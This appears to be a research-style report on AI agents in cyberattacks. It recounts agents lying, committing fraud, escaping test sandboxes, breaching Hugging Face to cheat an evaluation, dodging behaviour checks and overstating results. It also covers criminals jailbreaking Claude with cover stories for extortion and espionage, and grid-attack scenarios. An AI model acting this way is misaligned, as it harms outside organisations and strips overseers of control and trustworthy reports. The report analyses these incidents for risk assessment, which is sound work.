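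Physical consequences are even harder to reproduce. A range can record that an agent took over a simulated controller, but the harm from a real attack depends on what the equipment does next and how people respond. A test would have counted shutting down the treatment plant in Braham as a success, even though the taps there kept running.

In other ways, a real attack can be easier than a test. The Last Ones requires complete control of the network, but a ransomware gang may need only enough access to lock a few important computers. Real attackers can also take months, choose the weakest of many targets and step in when the agent gets stuck. A model could therefore be useful to criminals even if it fails a cyber range. Completing a range also doesn't guarantee that it would succeed against a competent security team.

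All these scores measure how well a model attacks when told to, so they don't show how often it would attack without being asked. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that attacked real organisations without being asked, and Astra also attacked unasked in AISI's later simulations.

None of these tests is described as simulating air traffic control. The ranges imitate company networks and one industrial control system, and Irregular's challenges use off-the-shelf products and general attack scenarios. A government or contractor could have tested an agent on a copy of an air traffic system without publishing the results. A realistic test would need radar and radio lines of different ages, backup routes, and controllers who could notice a fault and stop departures. It would also need to measure delays and loss of separation between aircraft, since an agent could take over many computers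 without affecting either. The existing results apply best to the office networks of airlines, airports and their suppliers, which look most like the ranges, and much less to the network that carries radar and radio signals.

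## AI agents that broke rules or entered real systems without being told to

In tests of attack skills, someone tells the agent to attack. An agent with another goal, such as making money or passing a test, would harm outsiders only if it lied, stole or broke into something while pursuing that goal. Agents have done all three, mostly in simulations or in tests with the usual safeguards switched off.

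### Agents with money to make

In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra describes the experiment closest to the fear of a money-making agent. In 2026 Chopra told AI agents to make money "by any means necessary". Each had a limited budget of tokens and would receive another million for every $100 it paid into a bitcoin wallet. Chopra told the agents they would die if they ran out of tokens.

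The agents used a simulated internet. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made up the search results, web pages and emails they received, and kept these consistent from one step to the next. In the two main runs Chopra reports, both agents started with no money and had the same tools, but the instructions gave one 10,000 tokens and the other 1 million.

Neither agent earned anything or tried to break into a computer. The agent with the small budget kept reminding itself to stay within the law, and ended by saying it would rather "die honest" than cheat a verification system. The agent with the large budget invented a name, date of birth, address and phone number for a website that asked for its real identity. It also applied for a $120 spreadsheet job with work experience it couldn't back up. Its most promising honest work was submitting five answers for a possible $10 tip, but it got no approval.

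With one run of each kind, the difference could easily be chance. If agents lied in half of all runs whatever their budget, two runs would still produce one liar and one honest agent half the time. Both agents also wrote early on that they seemed to be in a simulation. When Chopra added a line saying the world was real, the next agent became more suspicious. People often act differently when they think they are playing a game, and agents may too. Chopra doesn't name the model behind the agents, so nobody can compare it with others.

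The experiment also made survival unusually expensive, charging agents $100 per million tokens. That is more than 100 times what AISI's long runs with Claude Opus cost per token. At AISI's rate, a $10 tip would have bought about 12 million tokens.

In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model made more money than earlier ones, partly through dishonesty. It promised a customer a refund and never paid it, misled suppliers, and, in a version with competitors, fixed prices with rival machines. This was small-business fraud rather than hacking, and because the test was about trading, it can't show whether the agent would have attacked a supplier's network to get a better price.

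In 2023 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulation. The test showed that GPT-4, under pressure to make money, could use an illegal insider tip and then lie about it to its manager.

Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were training an agent called ROME to do software tasks by rewarding it when it succeeded. Security alerts led them to discover that it had begun using the training computers to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations in return for digital coins. Nobody had told it to do this or given it a goal of making money. An agent that took an airline's computing power in this way could cause an unintended outage. But the computers in this case belonged to ROME's own developers, and one training run is weak evidence that ROME was seeking money. It may have come across mining while trying out what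 its tools could do.

Agents whose goal is to make money seem to lie readily, at least in simulations, but these experiments don't show that they would attack a network for profit. The best evidence that an agent will break into a real company's systems to achieve its goal comes from agents that were trying to pass a test.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. At the time, OpenAI was measuring the agents' attack skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must turn that weakness into a working attack to retrieve a flag.

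The agents had instructions to use only the assigned weakness. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. However, to measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block its models from carrying out attacks.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

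The agents got software packages from a shared internal service. On 8 July some of them found ways to reach the internet through it and to use it as a message board. The fullest independent account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the research non-profits METR and Redwood Research. It reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

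OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were probably less than 4% of the total. This is weak evidence of restraint, because most agents never encountered the board. Of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

### Why they attacked, and what they reached

The agents broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find something there that would help them pass the evaluation. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the intrusion was, from the agent's point of view, "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". OpenAI similarly says the agents were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about how their work would be scored, though the two explanations overlap. In their sample of 100 agents that joined at the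 busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model made those classifications, and the investigators didn't check them closely.

The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of starting the board, agents had found a way to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They kept looking for another method because they believed that a checker would examine how they had obtained each flag, and this belief was part of the reason they broke into an outside company. OpenAI had not set up such a checker, so according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

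On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face passwords and other credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. In total they ran code on 41 servers, took internal credentials, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents also got into customer accounts at two other technology companies and used them to stage the attack.

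The harm could have spread much further, because many organisations download models and datasets from Hugging Face. It is a shared supplier, much as Collins Aerospace is for airports. But the attackers did not tamper with any public models or datasets, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

### Nine days to make the connection

On 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and some instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a similar board, but they decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

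Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the package service and it went down. Investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed that route, reported the weakness to the software's maker and allowed cyber tests to resume on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way out. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents hadn't yet understood how important the message board was.

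The outage on 4 July harmed only OpenAI, but it is the closest real example of an agent causing an outage by accident. The agents overloaded the service, which none of them had any reason to stop because they all depended on it.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing who was behind it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said an autonomous AI system carried out the intrusion from start to finish. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day, nine days after agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

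Luck also helped end the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them but couldn't identify it. Hugging Face therefore had far fewer attackers to deal with when it locked them out the next day.

OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, and it still took more than a week to learn what they had done. Criminals might run an agent on rented or stolen machines, where nobody would be monitoring it. An attack on an airline's dispatch system could ground flights long before anyone worked out where it came from.

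The consequences for OpenAI were mostly practical. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and later changed how it monitors its agents. It said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported his statement and predicted that the case would raise questions about liability. A person who had deliberately done the same things would probably have been prosecuted.

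### What the agents wrote as they worked

Investigators sampled transcripts of the agents' reasoning, the text a model produces while it works through a task, and found that agents often recognised they were going beyond what they had been asked to do. One noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it."

A few agents held back. One refused to take part because the activity looked malicious. Another found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. Wijk and colleagues concluded that these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, they found three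 to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried. Agents also looked for ways around automated checks on their behaviour, though the investigators found little evidence that they tried to deceive people at OpenAI.

Copies of an agent also worked together during the breach, which a long criminal operation without human help might require. No human had planned this cooperation. The agents divided up the work, developed signals such as "hold" and "veto", and passed on notes when their own time was running out. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. But they also overwrote each other's work, gave orders too quickly for anyone to object, and crashed several of their own runs, so a criminal group would want better discipline.

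These findings about motives are less certain than the counts of agents and messages. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

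### Other agents that reached real people and companies

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Mythos 5, one of the models involved, had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) explains that an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet, although the instructions described it as an offline simulation. An agent that believed those instructions would have had good reason to think the organisations were invented.

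AISI had a similar experience that month while comparing two cyber ranges. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, with the developers' filters switched off. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the activity also came from one long effort by a single agent.

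In that effort, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

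| Tests by | Internet access | What the agents had been told | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Blocked, but agents got around the block | To use only the assigned weakness | Break-in at Hugging Face and use of customer accounts at two other companies |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Open, through a faulty set-up | That they were in an offline simulation | Break-ins at three organisations |
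| AISI, July 2026 | Open on purpose | Nothing about what was off limits online | No harm found |

AISI has since measured how often agents behave like this in a full simulation, where they can't hurt anyone. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again with the developer's cyber filters off, completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they get from someone else.

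Astra's higher rate may reflect greater skill rather than a greater inclination to attack. AISI's figures count completed attacks, and in Irregular's tests Astra succeeded at long attacks about twice as often as Sol. But Astra's rate of unrequested attacks was 4.6 times Sol's, so skill may not explain the whole gap. The two sets of tests are too different to tell. Either way, a company that replaced Sol with Astra under these conditions should expect more unrequested attacks.

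Agents have also caused more mundane trouble during everyday work. In July 2025 Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on its user's computer, destroyed files it was supposed to reorganise because it didn't notice that an earlier command had failed. In March 2026 an agent at Meta posted technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the engineer using it. A colleague followed the advice, which exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. Neither agent broke into anything, but an agent with access to an airline's systems could make the same sort of mistake.

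METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. Nobody has counted the runs without such incidents, so their frequency is unknown.

### Dangerous goals or careless testing

One reading of these cases is that agents pursue goals dangerously and will harm outsiders if that helps them succeed. The other is that developers ran careless tests, removing safeguards and setting impossible tasks, and should have expected the agents to behave as they did.

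Much evidence supports the charge of carelessness. OpenAI gave all its agents a shared service through which they could reach each other and, eventually, the internet. It restarted the tests three days after that service failed. AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

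OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that, with the instructions and tools its customers normally use, the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about any one customer's agent, although OpenAI was testing its own safeguards after an embarrassing failure. But if the rate falls by a factor of 100 and 100 times as many agents are running, the expected number of incidents stays the same.

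Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to use only the assigned weakness, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going beyond it. In AISI's tests, some agents targeted outsiders even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic's incidents are easier to blame on the set-up, because the agents had been told that nothing in their environment was real.

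OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar conduct during training. In one exercise, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and earned its reward. Such probing became more common as the research model's training went on. The flaw in the exercise was accidental, but the model kept the habit it encouraged. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company regards the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions.

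One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The claim that it may be the last is speculation, based on the idea that more capable agents might do more damage, or hide it better, before anyone noticed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a more modest view among researchers, that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

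The Hugging Face breach seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to advertise how powerful the models were, although some commentators suspected one, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Hugging Face discovered the breach, went to the police and published its findings before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and OpenAI's own report includes many details that make the company look bad.

The two explanations are mostly compatible. Poor test design gave the agents an incentive to get out and a way to do it, and training had made them likely to try. Better tests would prevent many incidents at AI companies but would do little to stop criminals, who may recreate the same conditions on purpose. A gang would want an agent without filters, would tell it to keep trying, and might well give it a target it had no legitimate way to reach.

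### No disruption of critical infrastructure

None of these agents disrupted critical infrastructure. Their known victims were mostly technology companies and software developers, and in the public accounts no agent reached operational technology or an air traffic system. Hugging Face's servers run common cloud software rather than the unusual equipment found in much infrastructure.

The agents at Hugging Face met five of the six conditions for a serious outage. They had a capable model, plenty of computing power and access to the target, they reached systems that mattered to the company, and nobody stopped them for about two days. They did not meet the sixth condition, lasting damage. At least one agent could have shut down machines, but an outage would not have helped it pass its test. An agent told to collect a ransom would have a reason to cause an outage.

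## How criminals and states have used AI in real attacks

Criminals have told AI agents to help them collect ransoms. In the best-documented cases, the agents did most of the technical work, while a person picked the victims and set up the operation. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent stopping flights or shutting down a utility, though one tried to get into a water company's equipment.

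### Extortion by one person with an agent

The case that most closely matches fears of criminals using AI for profit is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. According to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. They included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal stole their data and threatened to publish it unless they paid in bitcoin. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

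The criminal gave Claude a file of preferred methods and a cover story that the attacks were authorised security tests. Claude then searched for ways in, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and copied data. It also chose which files to take, studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes.

Anthropic concluded that AI can give one operator the impact of a whole criminal team. That is plausible for the number of victims but less certain for the profit, because Anthropic gives no figure for actual payments. If all 17 victims had paid an amount in the usual range, the total would have been $1.3 million to $8.5 million.

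The criminal didn't lock any computers, because a threat to publish data works even if the victim's systems keep running. That makes this kind of extortion less dangerous to essential services than the list of victims suggests. But the criminal may have held back for business reasons. Anthropic published a simulated example of the reports Claude wrote after a break-in, and it lists destroying backups and encrypting the whole network as possible next steps.

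### Ransomware run by agents

CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that an attacker used an AI agent to run a ransomware attack in late June 2026. Sysdig, a cloud security company, considers it the first documented case and calls the attacker JadePuffer. The agent broke into one server, moved on to a more valuable one, encrypted data and left a ransom note. When one step failed, it had a corrected version running 31 seconds later.

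A person still chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also used a database password that it hadn't found on the victim's systems, so a person had probably obtained it earlier. But between the break-in and the ransom note, the agent seems to have made the decisions itself.

The attack was a poor way to make money. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack with no human* (2026), the agent never saved the decryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data by paying. Expel, another security company, notes in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) that there was no bitcoin address either. It describes the operation as unskilled and takes this as a reason not to panic.

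An attacker who is unlikely to make much money can still do serious damage. An experienced ransomware gang keeps the decryption key, because future victims won't pay if earlier ones didn't get their data back. A careless operator with a capable AI agent can permanently destroy data they meant only to hold for ransom. If the victim were an airline with poor backups, its flights could stay grounded even if it paid.

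The evidence comes from one security company, Sysdig, and one unnamed victim. Sysdig inferred that an AI model was directing the attack partly from the plain-language explanations in the attacker's code, which models tend to add. A person could have copied such code from a chatbot, but a 31-second repair makes that less likely.

A second ransomware attack was far more competent. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how agents broke into a company, mapped its network, found passwords in its code and took over administrator accounts in less than 10 hours. Unit 42 estimates that human attackers would normally have needed around two weeks. If that means ten eight-hour days, the agents were at least eight times as fast, but this comparison relies on Unit 42's estimate because no human team attacked the same company.

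The attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions. The agents failed at one step, when the company's controls on software changes stopped them from planting hidden access. During negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 about using advanced AI. This could have been a boast, but the investigators also found notes that agents had passed to one another. Security companies can profit from alarming stories about AI, so the details of what the agents did are more useful than claims about a new era.

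### An airline, an energy company and stolen AI accounts

Similar methods had spread to several other groups by September 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the nine months before that, describes several cases involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. At an airline, they got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes.

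Anthropic doesn't report that the criminals who broke into the airline reached the systems that dispatch its aircraft or schedule its crews. It attributes the claim about the chargers to the criminals, and doesn't report that they used the chargers to do damage. In both cases, criminals using AI got inside companies that run essential services, but they were apparently after data.

Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. An attack on a shared supplier could spread to airlines in the same way, although this affiliate wanted to copy customers' data rather than lock their computers.

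Several of these attackers also stole their access to the AI. Companies that build products on AI models have secret keys that let their software use a model and charge the cost to their account. An attacker with a stolen key can run an agent at the victim's expense, and the activity looks like the victim's own. According to Anthropic, one French-speaking political activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

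An AI agent trying to survive without human help has to pay for computing and pass identity checks, and stolen keys can let it avoid both. People arranged the thefts in these cases, but an agent able to break into companies could probably steal keys too. The access may not last long, because the owner can cancel a key once someone notices the bill.

The activist's campaign is also one of the few with a known number of targets. Of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked, the activist broke into at least 14. That is a third, far above the 0.1% chance per attempt used earlier to illustrate the effect of many low-effort attacks. But the victims were mostly political parties, media, think tanks and their suppliers, and the activist may have dropped harder targets before they were listed. The figure also counts break-ins, which fall far short of disrupting a national service.

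### The espionage campaign of 2025

States have used AI in much the same way to spy. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group that it says was sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

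The spies told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, decided when to move from surveying a network to attacking it, approved the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and decided which data to take.

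The 80–90% figure measures effort, not importance. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. People accounted for about 1–14% of the total time in these examples, but the attack was set up to wait for their approval.

Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, claiming to have found passwords that didn't work or secrets that were already public. The spies had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In spying, a false discovery mostly wastes time, but an agent that misunderstood a pump controller could ruin its own attack or cause unplanned damage.

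Outside security researchers criticised the account because they could check little of it. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or malicious files, that help other organisations look for the same intruder. Some critics also doubted that the AI had added much, since the group relied mainly on standard, freely available hacking tools.

Anthropic also makes a weak argument when it says that the attack's pace, several operations a second, proves the AI was working autonomously. That speed rules out a person typing each command, but an ordinary program can send requests that fast, so the pace doesn't show that Claude made the decisions.

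Later cases make the overall account more believable. Unit 42 found a similar division of labour in a different attack, and Anthropic's 2026 report includes technical traces for several of its cases. In one of them, Russian-speaking spies targeted Ukrainian and European governments, among others. Their AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and, when they did, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, who could previously slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools.

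### A water utility in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is the most relevant case report on AI and operational technology (OT), because the attack began in the utility's office network and moved towards its equipment. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

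The attacker had shown no interest in operational technology (OT), the systems that monitor and control the utility's equipment. While surveying the office network, Claude found a server connected to those systems. It identified the server's purpose, classified it as an important target, and read the manufacturer's documentation. It then tried many likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT.

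The attack therefore failed at an ordinary password prompt. Dragos says the AI added no new OT-specific capability, and that the company hasn't seen real attackers with agents able to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. But a newer model first completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in May 2026, after this attack took place, so a similar attempt with a more capable model might get further.

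Claude's discovery of the server is more worrying, because a thief with no knowledge of water systems might have ignored it. Claude identified the server as important within hours and started trying to get in. In this way, a data theft could turn into an attack on physical equipment that the thief had not planned.

### The warning about industrial controllers

On 19 August 2026, the NSA and four other agencies, including the FBI and CISA, warned about attackers using AI-written tools against Siemens PLCs (NSA, 2026). The targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

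According to NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers used AI to write and quickly revise scripts based on public information, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to make such tools, but they don't say by how much or explain how they know AI wrote the scripts.

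According to the advisory, the attackers were searching for poorly protected controllers, testing their tools, and reading and changing data on the devices. The agencies think this was probably preparation for disrupting critical infrastructure later. The advisory describes no confirmed damage, and mentions stopped production, injured workers and broken equipment only as things that unauthorised access "could" cause.

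There may be little difference between preparing an attack and causing damage, because an attacker who can change a controller's data may also be able to change what the equipment does. The attacks on American water systems in July 2026 seem to have needed little skill, so AI would help attackers most when they face better defences or unfamiliar equipment.

The agencies did not list aviation among the most targeted sectors. Airports also use industrial controllers, but nothing in the NSA's warning suggests that the attackers could interfere with radar or radio.

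### Why the rise in extortion doesn't measure the effect of AI

Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, counted about 1,500 extortion incidents in 2020 and about 7,100 in 2025, an average increase of 36% a year. But none of the attacks its own team analysed was fully automated by AI.

Most of the growth in extortion probably had causes other than AI. The chatbots that made AI widely available arrived only at the end of 2022, and the first well-documented case of an agent carrying out much of an extortion campaign dates from mid-2025. Meanwhile, criminals could rent ransomware instead of writing it, and many learned to extort money by threatening to publish data, without locking computers. Counts of extortion also tend to rely on victims that gangs name publicly, so they can rise because gangs name a larger share of their victims.

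Two yearly totals aren't enough to tell these causes apart. Steady growth of 36% a year would produce the same figures as four flat years followed by a jump in 2025, but only the jump would be consistent with AI agents being responsible. Even a jump would be weak evidence unless gangs that used AI had grown faster than gangs that didn't, and criminals don't publish that information.

The totals could also hide a real effect. If AI helps a gang steal ten times as much from each victim, the number of incidents stays the same. Defenders also use AI and may be blocking attacks that would otherwise have raised the count.

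Orange Cyberdefense's finding about automation is similarly limited. It is good evidence that fully autonomous attacks were rare, but poor evidence that AI made little difference. A fully autonomous attack would involve no people, and even JadePuffer relied on a person to choose the victim. In semi-autonomous attacks, AI may carry out most of the attack without leaving clear signs, since investigators often see the commands that ran on a victim's computers but not who or what wrote them.

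### How much AI helped at each stage

Anthropic judges how much AI helps attackers by speed, scale and depth. The recorded cases give strong evidence of gains in speed and scale. AI agents took hours to finish work that usually takes people days or weeks, and single operators attacked dozens of organisations. The evidence is more mixed on depth, meaning whether attackers can now do things they couldn't do before.

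The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on these cases.

| Stage | What AI did | Where people mattered | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | Searched and sorted large numbers of possible targets | Chose the target, or the kind of target | Moderate |
| Getting in | Wrote and corrected attack code, and tested passwords | Supplied some passwords and approved some attacks | Moderate, larger for unskilled attackers |
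| Moving through a network | Mapped systems, found more passwords and worked around errors | Set goals and approved sensitive steps | Large |
| Using stolen data | Sorted and summarised it, and estimated its value | Decided what to take and checked the results | Large |
| Disrupting physical equipment | Wrote tools for PLCs and recognised a route towards OT | Unclear, as there is no confirmed disruption | Unproven |
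| Getting paid | Suggested ransoms and wrote the notes | Negotiated and handled the money | Small to moderate |

AI seems to have helped most in the middle of an attack, when the work is long, repetitive and mostly done on ordinary computers. AISI's simulated company networks also test this stage best. There is much less evidence about the stage that matters most for critical infrastructure.

AI may also be making attacks somewhat more sophisticated, although most of the break-ins still relied on stolen passwords, unpatched software and phishing. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique, but some of them involved new or possibly new flaws. The activist used AI to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in common website software and got into at least four sites. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, had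 agents search for weaknesses in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month.

Attacks in which the agent acted more independently weren't always more harmful. Anthropic reports that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. The two ransomware cases also suggest that an attacker's competence still matters. JadePuffer's agent could break in and encrypt data, but the attack had no workable way of collecting a ransom. The attacker in Unit 42's case used agents to take over much of a company and then negotiated.

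Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous users stood out for how well they coordinated AI tools rather than for their technical skill. The most common use was making attack tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts did, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The data covers only users Anthropic caught, so it leaves out criminals who hid better or ran a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

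The recorded attacks also did not use the most capable models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos and Fable models and credits this partly to their safeguards, though it may have missed some. The recorded attacks are therefore a poor guide to what criminals could do with the models that completed AISI's hardest cyber ranges.

People stayed involved in these attacks to check the agents' work, because the agents made mistakes, and to choose the victims and handle the money, because those decisions mattered most to them. Better models will need less checking, so criminals will probably do less of it. They would then be less likely to notice when an agent sent to steal data starts trying passwords on a water utility's control systems.

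## Estimates of how large and how likely such an attack is

No recorded attack involving AI has come close to the larger thresholds for a catastrophe, so estimates for a catastrophic attack depend on scenarios, surveys and expert judgement. The scenarios give a fairly good idea of what such an attack would require, but forecasts of whether or when one will happen are much less reliable.

### A $100 billion attack on the power grid

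The most useful scenario is an attack on the US power grid. In a July 2026 study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Matthew van der Merwe estimates that an AI-enabled cyberattack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is 700 million person-days without power, at about $143 of damage each.

This would be about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. In the best-known case, in December 2015, hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. That is at most about 56,000 customer-days, or roughly 12,500 times less. The United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), although a senior energy official said the threat was growing.

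Van der Merwe found no single technical obstacle that keeps attackers from causing such a blackout. The main constraint seems to be coordination, because attackers would have to combine many skills to attack dozens to hundreds of targets. The American grid is also spread out, with more than 7,000 power plants on three separate networks, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*.

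An attack is harder to keep hidden when it involves more targets. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers need hidden access to 50 utilities for six months, and each utility has a 2% chance per month of discovering them. The chance that no utility discovers them is about 0.2%, compared with about 55% if they need only five utilities. One discovery can also ruin the rest of the operation, because the utility may warn the others.

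Attackers can reduce this problem by choosing more targets than they need to disable. The Council on Foreign Relations noted in 2017 that, in a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's of London, only 10% of the targeted generators had to fail to cause a widespread blackout. But most of the $100 billion depends on keeping the power off while thousands of engineers try to restore it.

AI agents could also do some of the coordination. The agents that broke into Hugging Face divided up their work without a human plan, though they often got in each other's way. If coordination is what limits attackers, better teamwork between agents may matter more than greater skill at breaking into a single computer.

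### Why $10 billion may be a better threshold

Van der Merwe considers attacks on the grid that cause $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier. His finding about coordination suggests why, since a smaller blackout should require fewer simultaneous break-ins or less time holding off repairs. At the same cost per person-day, $10 billion would mean 10 million people without power for a week, or 100 million for about 17 hours. Seventeen hours is probably too short, because the cost per day tends to rise as food spoils and backup generators run out of fuel.

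Some attackers may also prefer a smaller blackout. In the large-grid scenario from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a highly capable group wants to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. About 1 million customers lose power, roughly a hundredth the scale of van der Merwe's scenario.

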